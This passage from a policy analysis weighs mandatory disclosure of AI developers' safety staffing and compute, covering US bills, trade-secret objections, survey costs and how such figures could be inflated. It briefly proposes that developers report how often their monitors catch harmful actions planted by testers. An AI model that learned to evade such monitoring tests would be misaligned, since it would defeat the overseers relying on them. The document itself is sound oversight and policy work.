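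Under the same framework, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the evaluator would publish a review of the developer's evaluations and risk reports. Developers could include resource figures in their risk reports, but a general duty to describe risks doesn't require them to. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard to game. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for SB 53 and another that it treats as its real policy. A law on resource figures could prevent a similar split by requiring a company to reconcile any figure it publishes elsewhere with the one in its legally required report.

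Congress also has several bills before it. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to explain publicly how they use risk assessments to decide whether to deploy a model internally, send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would require reports on some models that a company uses only internally, including those that can materially speed up AI research without prompting. The government would learn more about what models can do and how companies manage the risks, but these duties don't cover the number of people or the amount of compute behind that work.

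Fist and colleagues want companies to share more about how far they have automated their research, but they recommend doing this voluntarily and would limit legal mandates for public disclosure to risk management. A developer's safety staffing could reasonably count as risk management. Its total R&D compute is harder to fit into that category, although the share of compute used for safety means little without the total.

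### Objections

Trade secrets are the most serious concern. War on the Rocks points out that even a series of aggregate figures may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with data on electricity use and hiring. If Larkfield published its compute shares every two weeks and capabilities work jumped from 40 to 60 percent, competitors could guess that it had begun a large training run. An annual report would reveal much less. The auditor could still receive the fortnightly figures, and the company could publish quarterly averages after a delay, but the public would then learn of a sudden cut in safety research some months late.

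The analysis recommends separating the information needed to check compliance from the secrets around it, and letting the inspected company verify what inspectors collect and keep. It describes the technical methods for doing this as unproven against a hostile government. A yearly disclosure by an American company is an easier case, since its auditor works under a contract and can face penalties for leaks. Fist and colleagues also consider these concerns manageable. They argue that leading companies in the US and China probably already understand the industry's general technical metrics, and that the public interest in how each company automates its research outweighs the commercial sensitivity of that information.

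Recording compute takes less extra work than recording staff time. Providers already record chip time for billing, while few companies ask researchers to keep time sheets. A small staff survey wouldn't be precise enough. If Larkfield surveyed 300 of its 2,500 staff at random and 4 percent worked on safety research, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points in either direction. Surveying everyone in four separate weeks would be more reliable. If each person needed an hour per survey, it would take 10,000 hours a year, which is between five and six full-time jobs, or about 0.2 percent of Larkfield's workforce. Smaller developers could be exempt or use broader categories.

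Companies that spread safety work across product teams might fear that a published figure would make them look careless. Anthropic made a similar complaint about an outside count of its safety staff. Counting FTE by task addresses this by including part-time work outside the safety team, but it also makes the total easy to inflate. If 1,000 engineers each claimed that a tenth of their work was safety research, Larkfield would gain 100 FTE and double its figure. The sample disclosure therefore has a separate line for people who spend at least half their time on safety research, and an auditor could ask a sample of the others what they did.

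None of the ten rules can stop a company from filling a quota with useless work. The Digital Services Act suggests a partial remedy by requiring platforms to report how accurate their moderation is as well as how many moderators they have. Developers could similarly report how often their monitors catch harmful actions planted by testers. Basic research has no comparable measure, because a good project may find nothing. Evaluators would instead have to read a sample of projects and judge whether a competent researcher would have thought them worth doing. Regulators could also require disclosure for a year or two before setting any minimum, to learn what companies did before they had a quota to meet.
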